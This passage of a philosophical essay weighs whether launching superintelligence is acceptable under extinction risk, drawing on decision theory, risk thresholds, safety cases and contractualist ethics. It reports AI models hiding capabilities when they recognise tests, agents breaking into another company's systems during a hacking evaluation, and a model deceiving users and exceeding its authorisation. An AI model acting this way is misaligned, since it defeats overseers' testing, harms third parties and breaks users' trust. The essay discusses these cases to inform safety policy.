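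A limit on how bad things can be is harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas point out that another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. But if the value of happiness has a limit and the disvalue of suffering doesn't, k grows without limit as the possible population grows. That could make s-risks decisive even at very low probabilities, which brings back the recklessness the limit was meant to avoid.

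Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* suggests that it may be best to accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of creating an astronomical number of happy lives. He argues that always refusing gambles like the research has worse implications than sometimes accepting them. Always refusing can make the ranking of options absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability, or make the ranking depend on remote events that nobody can affect. Suppose that value has an upper limit and includes the happiness of everyone who ever lived. Learning that the ancient Egyptians were happier than historians thought would mean that the world is closer to the limit, which could change whether a gamble today is worth taking. Wilkinson defends this argument against later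 objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

This is a serious defence of following expected value in strange cases, although many people will find its conclusion harder to believe than the implications of rejecting it. But the dispute about launching superintelligence mostly concerns probabilities between 1% and 50%. A 10% chance of extinction is worth taking seriously whatever we think about tiny probabilities, just as someone who wouldn't pay Pascal's mugger still has good reason not to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Sagan's 500 trillion future people would outweigh the present population even if humanity had only a 1% chance of lasting long enough for them to exist.

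Some arguments about AI do rely on tiny probabilities. A donor or engineer might multiply a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe by 10³⁸ lives and conclude that the work matters more than anything else they could do. That conclusion relies on fanaticism, but a government that can cut the risk from 10% to 5% can justify doing so without it.

A company could also use a reckless theory to defend the kind of launch that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to kill everyone, by pointing to a tiny chance of an immense future. But the company would have to show that waiting could not produce that future more safely, and by Bostrom's own figures humanity has millions of years to try.

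The devil's trades also resemble the repeated AI releases that Häggström warns about, because in both cases each step may look worth taking even if the whole series would probably end in disaster.

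## Risk aversion, precaution and limits on probability

Someone who maximises expected years of life would be indifferent between 700 more years for certain and a 50% chance of 1,400. Many people would take the 700. They may value every extra year equally and still dislike the gamble. To allow for this attitude, people have proposed giving bad outcomes extra weight, guarding against the worst case when nobody knows the probabilities, or refusing any risk above a fixed limit.

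### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* describes a birdwatcher who can visit one of two reserves. At the first she is certain to see ten new species. At the second she has a 60% chance of seeing 20 and a 40% chance of seeing none. The expected number of new species is higher at the second, at 12, but many people would choose the first, and that doesn't seem unreasonable.

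The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It is called risk-weighted expected utility. To value a gamble, a person starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With two outcomes, the value is

bad + r(p) × (good − bad)

where p is the probability of the good outcome and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. For a cautious person r(p) is smaller than p, and a common example is r(p) = p². The birdwatcher would then give her 60% chance a weight of 0.36. The second reserve would be worth 7.2 species to her, so she would choose the first.

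Bostrom compares 40 years of life for certain with a launch that leads either to 1,400 years or to immediate death. If people square the probability of the better outcome, launching at an extinction risk of x is better when (1 − x)² × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any risk below about 83%. The limit on expected value is about 97%. Squaring lowers the limit by a larger proportion when people have less to gain.

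| What a launch offers | Limit on expected value | Limit with probabilities squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 83% |
| The same, with future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 25% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% | 18% |

Lowering the first limit to 10% would require an r of about p³⁴. A birdwatcher that cautious would rather see one species for certain than have a 90% chance of seeing 35. So anyone who expects lifespans 35 times as long will need a reason other than risk aversion to refuse a 10% risk.

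Risk aversion doesn't change the best launch date in Damon Binder's model, where every date leads either to a flourishing future or to extinction. The best date is the one that makes the flourishing future most likely. A risk-averse planner might give that outcome less weight, for example by squaring its probability, but the same date would still have the highest probability after squaring.

It matters whether people face their risks separately or together. If everyone on Earth took a medicine that kills one patient in ten, about 7.2 billion people would almost certainly survive. A launch with a 10% risk of extinction has the same expected number of survivors, but either eight billion people survive or nobody does. A planner who squares probabilities and considers the total number of survivors would value the launch as if only about 6.5 billion people survived.

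Critics object that people who follow Buchak's theory may abandon their own plans. Suppose the birdwatcher tosses a coin. If it lands tails, a friend will show her 20 new species, and if it lands heads, she must choose a reserve. Before the toss, planning to visit the risky reserve gives her an 80% chance of seeing 20 species, which is worth 12.8 to her. Planning to visit the safe one guarantees her at least ten species and gives her a 50% chance of 20, which is worth 12.5. So she plans to take the risk, but if the coin lands heads she will prefer the safe reserve. Buchak's defenders can answer that the birdwatcher cares about the whole pattern of possible outcomes, and that the toss has changed it. Still, a government that followed the theory might spend years preparing a launch and then reverse its decision at the last moment without having learned anything new about the danger.

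Buchak also thinks that people who choose for others should be cautious by default, as *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* explains. This seems right for AI developers. A founder who enjoys risk may gamble with his own savings, but his enjoyment is not a reason to expose everyone else to a possible catastrophe.

### When risk aversion favours extinction

Longtermists, who think that the far future matters enormously, usually want to reduce the risk of extinction. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that reducing that risk makes both a long happy future and a long miserable one more likely. For a sufficiently risk-averse person, the added chance of a miserable future can matter more, even if it is smaller than the added chance of a happy one.

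Cardiff University simplifies the choice to three futures: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives, or a trillion miserable ones. Let their values be 0, 1 and −1, respectively. If humanity survives, the future is happy with probability h and otherwise miserable. Someone who squares probabilities starts at the worst value, −1, then adds h² for the improvement to 0 and h² for the improvement to 1, so survival is worth 2h² − 1. With a 65% chance of happiness, survival has an expected value of 0.3 but a risk-weighted value of about −0.16, which is worse than extinction. By this measure, survival is better than extinction only if the chance of happiness is above about 71%.

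In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew concludes that theories of this kind sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. He expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject longtermists' assumptions about morality or value, but he takes no position himself on what to conclude.

Risk aversion does not always favor caution about extinction. If we consider only people alive today and assume their lives will stay good, extinction is the worst outcome, so risk aversion counts against a dangerous launch. But if we fear that the long-run future could be miserable, extinction falls between a good future and a miserable one, and risk aversion may make it look comparatively attractive.

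*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very risk-averse person might do better to work on the dangers that could make the future miserable. In the example, raising the chance of happiness from 65% to 75% would make survival worth 0.125, which is better than extinction. The paper also appeals to a version of the non-identity problem. Our choices affect both who will exist and how those people will feel about risk, so we can't just look up their attitudes and follow them.

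*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* raises a more basic problem about people who will be born only if humanity survives. It makes no sense to ask how well off they can expect to be under a gamble that might prevent their birth, so respect for their attitudes to risk can't settle whether to take it. This objection doesn't affect the choice between 40 years and 1,400, since everyone alive today exists whatever happens.

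A reader commenting on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, an online version of Pettigrew's argument, suggests that the birdwatcher may be trying to avoid the disappointment of seeing no birds. If people are cautious mainly to avoid disappointment, their caution gives them less reason to avoid extinction, since nobody would be left to feel disappointed.

### Planning for the worst case

These methods all require probabilities, but maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not. Nobody could always follow this rule, since it would forbid crossing a road to visit a friend.

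The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that maximin is reasonable under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls:

- The people deciding don't know the probabilities, or have strong reasons to distrust the figures they have.
- They care little about gaining more than the safest option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
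- The outcomes they worry about are realistic.

A launch comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, since the published estimates of the risk are, in Hinton's words, wild guesses. But people aren't completely ignorant, and someone who is confident that the risk is between 1% and 50% knows enough to refuse a launch that would only make life more convenient.

The danger also seems realistic enough. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Several leading developers have since put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

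Whether a launch meets the condition about gains depends on the person. A healthy 20-year-old who would be content with an ordinary lifespan may care little about living for centuries. A man with terminal cancer who has only a few months to live without a cure may care about almost nothing except getting one.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but refusing to launch may also lead to it, for example through an engineered pandemic. If extinction is the worst case of both options, maximin ranks them equally. But if someone thinks that lasting mass suffering is worse than extinction, and that only one option could lead to it, maximin rules that option out however small the chance.

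A defender of maximin could break the tie by choosing the option with the lower chance of the worst outcome. But that requires probabilities again, because it means comparing the danger of a launch with the background risk. I think Gardiner's conditions are a good reason to reject a dangerous launch that offers modest benefits, but they don't settle whether to allow one that might save billions of lives.

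#### Delay and irreversible harm

Druzin and colleagues use a broader precautionary principle than maximin: where serious harm is possible, people should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if the delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They accept that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if they are right about the law, a duty to take preventive measures doesn't specify how safe AI must be.

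The irreversibility of extinction gives some support to waiting, since a government that waits a year can still launch the year after. But waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies before the launch, and Bostrom worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. The argument is therefore strongest for a limited delay in which researchers can learn something useful.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues from evolutionary history for a duty of caution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival. Klotz suspects that general intelligence is itself dangerous to those who have it, so even a well-aligned AI would inherit the danger.

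This is weak evidence because horseshoe crabs are among the rare long-term survivors, and nearly all extinct species also lacked general intelligence. Humans are the only species in Klotz's comparison that has it, and it may help people prevent disasters, such as asteroid impacts, that wiped out other animals.

### A fixed limit

A simpler rule is to choose a maximum probability of extinction and refuse to exceed it. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed calling this number a person's Faust parameter, and he set his own at 2%. Häggström reports that Aaronson would not consider a risk below 2% a good enough reason to halt AI development. Humanity faces many other threats, and Aaronson thinks the hope that AI will save people from them is worth a 2% risk.

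That reason depends on how large the other threats are. In Binder's model, if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, 2% is the right risk to accept when other threats carry about a 0.2% chance of extinction a year. If that chance is lower, the accepted risk should be lower too. Aaronson's figure might be reasonable, but someone who defends it needs to estimate the risk from other threats.

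A 2% risk of human extinction means 160 million expected deaths among people alive today. Häggström considers a much stricter limit of one in a million for a single model, GPT-5, and finds that it still means 8,000 expected deaths. The figure rises to 10 billion if we also count the 10¹⁶ future people who could live on Earth by one of Bostrom's more conservative estimates. Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths seriously but doesn't conclude that the risk is forbidden, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He doesn't name his own limit but says it is far below the present danger.

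A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die every 70 minutes anyway. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what people get in return. It would be worth taking for a system that cured most diseases, but hard to defend for a slightly better chatbot.

#### How risks add up

A developer who accepts the same small risk with each release takes a large total risk over many releases. If the risks are independent and each release has a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. At one release a month, 35 releases would take less than three years.

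To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each release could have a risk of only about 0.06%. The 2% limit would also need to cover all companies together, because if five companies each kept their own total to 2%, the combined risk would be almost 10%.

The risks may not be independent, however. If the danger depends on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods can produce a safe superintelligence, the releases may be mostly safe or mostly dangerous. The total risk would then grow more slowly, and each safe release would be some evidence that the next one is safe too. But that evidence is weak when each model is much more capable than the last, because we learn little about a system that has the power to take over from one that lacked it.

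### The atomic bomb and the particle colliders

Physicists have had to decide before how small a chance of destroying the world is acceptable. Some on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere by starting nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined this in a report dated 1946, the year after the first test. They found that burning air would always lose energy faster than fusion produced it. The margin shrank to a factor of only about 1.6 at higher temperatures, but the bombs then planned could not reach those temperatures. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

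Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, is often credited with a numerical limit. In a 1959 article, the writer Pearl Buck reported him saying that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had done some of the first calculations, later insisted that ignition was impossible and that nobody had found such a probability, so Compton's limit may never have guided the decision. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the limit would have allowed some 7,000 expected deaths, close to Häggström's figure for GPT-5.

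The next well-known case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened in New York State in 2000. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the rest of the Earth into more of itself. Reviewers for the laboratory argued that accepted physics ruled this out. They also pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years, in some cases with comparable energies, without destroying it. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used similar evidence to put the chance of catastrophe below two in a hundred million.

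In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that these limits were much less reassuring than they sounded. With six billion people alive, the CERN limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the most conservative limit in the laboratory's review allowed up to 60,000. These figures are upper bounds, not predictions, and Kent was asking whether physicists had shown enough to justify going ahead. He argued that to match ordinary policy on radiation hazards, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

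A 1% risk from superintelligence is ten trillion times Kent's yearly limit. He set that limit for colliders, which mostly produce knowledge, so it is too strict for a technology that might save billions of lives. But the collider physicists had much better evidence than AI developers have. They could use well-tested theories and billions of years of natural collisions, while nobody has ever observed a superintelligence.

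### When the safety argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed the collider debate in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny risk, they are giving the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. The total risk has to include the possibility that it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

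Suppose a team claims that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but their argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the team's figure. Refining the team's calculation would hardly lower the total, which would still be one in a million even if they claimed a risk of zero.

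Experts do make mistakes of this kind. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American physicists expected an explosion of about six megatons. It reached 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The formula gives an even more discouraging result for AI, because the risk of catastrophe may be high if the safety argument is flawed. If that risk is 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw puts the total risk at one in a thousand or more. To bring the total below one in a million, developers would need an argument with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of being flawed, and current alignment science offers nothing close to that.

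A second argument can help if it would fail for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. But developers' arguments often share an assumption, such as that the AI system is not deceiving its testers, and if that assumption is false, all of the arguments can fail together.

People who are certain of disaster can also be wrong. If an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction but has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 5%, the overall risk is about 80%. Allowing for error makes very low and very high estimates less extreme, but the risk in this example is still far above any limit that Aaronson or Häggström would accept.

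### Who must show what

When nobody knows how large a risk is, the decision often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a launch is safe, which makes uncertainty a reason to wait. Under Max More's Proactionary Principle, the launch goes ahead unless critics can show that it is dangerous. Häggström's rule seems fairer because developers create the danger, know the most about their systems and expect to profit from them.

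Häggström argues that the tests developers run before a release cannot meet this burden. The tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter. A model clever enough to recognise a test may hide what it can do, so developers can trust the results only if they already know it won't deceive them. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe.

Events have since supported his last point. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

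#### Proposed limits

In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate what he called the Compton constant, the probability that a race to build superintelligence ends with humans losing control. He put it above 90%. If companies published their calculations, outsiders could see which assumptions produced a low number, but the companies would still need to agree on what probability is acceptable.

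Amodei proposed in June 2026 that governments require technical testing of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and regulate it somewhat like aircraft. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* covers Anthropic's accompanying proposals. Aviation regulators generally require that a failure capable of destroying an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Engineers can defend such a figure because they understand how the parts fail and have records from many earlier flights. No developer could defend a similar figure for superintelligence today, so a regulator that applied the aviation standard literally would not let anyone launch it.

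OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes limiting capability instead, by setting thresholds for how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but gives no number for any of them.

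Perplexity is much easier to measure than the probability of extinction, but it is useful as a limit only if it tracks how dangerous a system is. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

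A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (September 2026) asks developers to agree on a common pace that third parties can verify, until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. This would make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own evidence. But safety research could advance faster than capabilities and still leave a 10% risk of extinction.

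#### Safety cases

Other industries often use a safety case to meet the burden of proof. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" there means posing no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

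OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, should continue only with structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop unexpected complexity as they become more capable.

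In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how the review would work. The training team writes the safety case, covering alignment training, the barriers that contain the model and the monitoring of its behaviour. Someone outside that team then looks for flaws, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the documents, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run stops automatically.

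The written dissent is a sensible response to the problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg identified, because its author looks for ways the safety argument could be wrong. The veto also lets one worried leader stop a run. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice.

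The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only the training of a model, not its use inside the company or its release to the public. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that in testing had deceived users about its actions and gone beyond what they had authorised.

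That decision shows that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. But the leaders who can veto a run work for the company that wants to train the model, and the procedure doesn't specify how high the risk of catastrophe must be before they should use the veto.

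## Whether imposing the risk wrongs the people exposed

A launch could stay within an agreed limit on risk and still be unfair to some of the people it endangered. In the taxi with the ill passenger, jumping the bridge lowers the expected number of deaths but endangers passengers who were safe. The expected number of deaths doesn't show who gains and who loses. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains that someone who maximises expected utility can always justify a loss to one person by a large enough gain to another. By that standard, endangering a stranger to make money is no worse than endangering oneself for the same reward.

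Most people think he acts much worse. Philosophers have tried to explain why by appealing to the stranger's rights or to what people can justify to one another.

### A right against risk

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. He points the revolver at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger, but it doesn't fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Smith (2024) discusses this case in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, with reference to Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Imposing Risks*. The sleeper suffers no harm, but a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the man, and a court could punish him. Smith treats these as signs that the man infringed the sleeper's rights. If people had a right only against actual harm, the man would have infringed no right, and a reckless AI launch that happened to go well would wrong nobody.

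A right against every risk would be much too broad. Making toast has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, but the neighbour has no right to forbid it. A right against only those risks above some threshold, say one in 500,000, would allow toast but seems too narrow. Suppose the man with the revolver picks it at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The sleeper's risk is now one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but it still seems wrong to pull the trigger for fun.

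A threshold also has trouble with risks to large groups. In a case that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, giving the neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. He can also dump it in a river with a million people downstream, giving each of them a one-in-a-million chance. Only dumping it in the pond exceeds the threshold, although using the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

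Most developers' estimates of the risk from AI are far above any plausible threshold. The river case is more relevant to a model with a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, the figure Häggström considered for GPT-5. Each person's risk might be below the threshold even though the expected death toll from launching the model would be 8,000.

McCarthy concludes that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine without asking if nothing else will save his life. Smith objects that this makes rights too weak, because even wanting toast could justify infringing one. Thomson compared rights to high cards rather than trumps, which suggests that they outweigh most other considerations but not all. On that view, saving many lives might justify exposing people to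 a serious risk from AI, but convenience or profit would not.

Smith proposes judging a risk by how abnormal the harm would be as well as by how probable it is. A toaster burning down a house is abnormal because it calls for an explanation, whereas a revolver firing when the loaded chamber comes up is not, since that chamber was as likely as any other. So it may matter whether an AI catastrophe would be a freak malfunction or, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the ordinary result of present training methods. But even if it would be a malfunction, a 10% chance of killing everyone would still be a good reason not to launch.

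### Paying people for the risk

Robert Nozick defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but he thought that compensation could make some risky activities acceptable. He defined full compensation as enough to leave a person no worse off than if nobody had done the harmful act (quoted in Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*). For example, a railway company might be allowed to run trains that sometimes set fire to crops if it pays the farmers for what they lose.

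After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Even if some people survived a catastrophe, no payment could make the dead as well off as they would otherwise have been. Nozick also recognised that people may fear a harm even when they know they would receive full compensation, and they have more reason to fear a harm that nobody can compensate them for.

A company could pay people before the launch instead. Suppose everyone accepted $1,000 for a 1% chance of death, which values a life at only $100,000. Paying eight billion people would cost $8 trillion.

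Endörfer thinks that paying people in advance for bearing a risk is often not enough. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. The risk to Jeb was one in a million, and $500,000 would compensate him for the injury, so a payment of 50 cents beforehand would have had the same expected value as compensation afterwards. But it would be callous to tell him after the accident that he had already been compensated. An AI company could set money aside for the victims of a limited disaster, but it could compensate people for extinction only in advance.

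The company might say that it has already compensated everyone by giving them a chance of a much longer life. Whether that is enough depends on how much each person can expect to gain.

### Hansson's test

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, and asks when other considerations can override it. He calls this the exemption problem (Knutsson 2025, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*). He answers that people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

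Road traffic comes fairly close. Drivers endanger one another in similar ways, and each benefits from being able to drive. People who don't drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries. Speed limits and driving tests reduce the danger, and insurance pays many of the people who are hurt.

Advanced AI does much worse on this test. If a launch kills everyone, a farmer in Malawi dies along with the company's chief executive. If it goes well, the executive may become enormously rich, while the farmer may have to wait years for the new medicines. Drivers also expose each other to similar danger, but only rival developers, not the farmer, expose the executive to anything comparable.

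Who makes the decision also matters. Knutsson thinks it is especially bad to risk someone else's life, rather than your own, to make yourself a fortune. AI developers are not quite doing that, because they risk their own lives too, but they still decide for people who would receive a much smaller share of the gains.

Hansson's test could allow a launch if governments guaranteed everyone access to the medical benefits and gave people in every country some say in the decision. Each person would also need to gain enough to make the risk worthwhile. This last condition becomes harder to meet as the danger rises, because people with long lives ahead of them have more to lose.

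The purpose of the launch also affects how easily anyone can justify it. Knutsson thinks that getting an injured person to hospital can justify driving a little too fast and putting pedestrians in slightly more danger, but that making someone's pleasure more intense cannot. Launching a superintelligence to cure cancer would resemble the trip to hospital, but a 10% chance of killing everyone is far more than a slight increase in danger.

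### Is driving to work any different?

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that people who appeal to rights can't consistently oppose building advanced AI. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he points out that we risk running somebody over when we drive to work, and giving someone flu when we talk to them. If these acts are permissible, he says, exposing others to a risk of death can't be wrong in itself. He adds that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has already accepted consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone determine whether it is right.

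Decker is right that the mere existence of a risk proves little, but a non-consequentialist can still care about its size. A pedestrian can object more strongly to a 10% chance of death than to a one-in-a-million chance without adding up anyone else's losses.

The comparison with traffic is also less favourable to AI developers than it may appear. An American has roughly a one-in-9,000 chance of dying on the road each year, from all driving combined. A launch with a 1% risk of killing everyone would expose her at once to as much danger as about 90 years of traffic. She might accept that for a large improvement in medicine. At a 10% risk, the equivalent would be 900 years, and developers could no longer support their case by pointing to the risk she already accepts on the road.

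### What nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed judging acts by whether we can justify them to each person. On his view, called contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only for personal reasons, such as the harm it would do to someone in their position, and they can't combine their objections with other people's. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative principle would put a much greater burden on someone else.

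Endörfer imagines killing a man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Someone who adds up benefits might favour killing him if the number of people is large enough. A contractualist compares Bob's death with the discomfort of any one of the others, and Bob clearly has the stronger complaint. By the same reasoning, making life slightly more convenient for billions of people can't justify a substantial risk of killing even one person.

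Rahul Kumar developed this approach in *Risking and Wronging* (2015). *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* summarises his view as the claim that one person wrongs another by failing to treat them as someone who is owed a justification. On this view, a company that launched an AI while ignoring the interests of the people it put at risk would wrong them even if no catastrophe followed, because it would not have treated them as owed a justification for the risk.

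Kumar thinks air travel is justifiable even to Jeb, as long as airlines take due care and compensate those they injure. Yunmeng Cai, another contractualist, adds that people can reject a risk if the same benefit is available at lower risk. Inspecting an aeroplane's engines before take-off is only a small burden on passengers. Delaying superintelligence may also lower the risk, but people who die during the delay never get the benefit, so Cai's condition does not by itself show that developers must wait.

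#### Frick's vaccines

Contractualists disagree about when to measure a person's complaint. On the ex ante version, the complaint depends on the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. On the ex post version, if we know that a practice will injure somebody, that person's complaint depends on the full injury, even though nobody yet knows who will be injured.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

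- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed, but 1,000 children whom we can already identify will die.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1. If perfect health is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for her and Vaccine 1 is worth 8. Anyone choosing only for Ann would give her Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. When some of the children die, we can tell their parents that we did what was best for their child given what we knew.

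If we chose Vaccine 3, we could not say this to the parents of the 1,000 identified children, so Frick would choose Vaccine 1 instead. On the ex post version, Vaccine 1 is also better than Vaccine 2, because somebody will almost certainly die from the virus if we choose Vaccine 2.

Rüger objects that Frick gives too much importance to whether we can identify the victims. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass, and the other 25 are made of thicker glass. The villain will either shoot the hostage in the ordinary box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, in which case those hostages will survive but be permanently disfigured. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her life. Rüger then makes the boxes opaque, so nobody knows who is in which.

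Suppose life is worth 10 to an unharmed hostage and 9.5 to a disfigured one. If nobody knows which hostage is in which box, each has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the other boxes. Frick's view therefore implies that we should let Zeta die. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make that permissible.

The same objection applies to a launch that would certainly kill one person in ten and lengthen everyone else's life. Many people would regard this as mass killing even if nobody knew in advance who would die. On the ex ante version, it could be acceptable in that case, because each person's prospects might improve.

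#### Why the ex post version may permit a launch

The ex post version seems stricter, but it would forbid flying unless people injured on the ground receive enough compensation. If one person in a million under the flight paths will suffer a severe injury and ten million people live there, we can expect about ten injuries. Each victim loses much more than any passenger would lose without air travel. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists who extend such limits to ordinary conduct would rule out all action. She thinks many of their other principles amount to adding up harms and benefits under a different name.

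Endörfer answers that compensation can make air travel acceptable under ex post contractualism. He also counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is almost certain to happen to somebody. If a harm is less certain than that, he allows contractualists to give the complaint less weight the less likely the harm is.

An AI launch with a 10% risk of extinction has a 90% chance of harming nobody, so the deaths are not foreseeable by Endörfer's definition. The contractualist who forbids uncompensated air travel because it will injure ten people may then reduce everyone's complaint against the launch by 90%. Complaints against a launch that was certain to kill ten people and spare everyone else would not be reduced. This seems to be a weakness in the ex post version rather than a defence of the launch. It also means the choice between the two versions matters less for extinction than for ordinary accidents.

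### The complaint of the young against the old

On the ex ante version, people of different ages have very different complaints. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life and a failed one kills everyone immediately. A 25-year-old who would otherwise live another 55 years would live another 75 if the launch succeeded, so she can expect to gain only if the risk of failure is below 27%. An 80-year-old with eight years left can expect to gain at any risk below 71%. These figures are based on certain lifespans and a choice between launching now and never launching.

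| Age | Years left without a launch | Highest risk at which the person gains | Change in expected years at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 21% | −8.5 |
| 25 | 55 | 27% | −2.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 40% | +5.0 |
| 80 | 8 | 71% | +11.6 |

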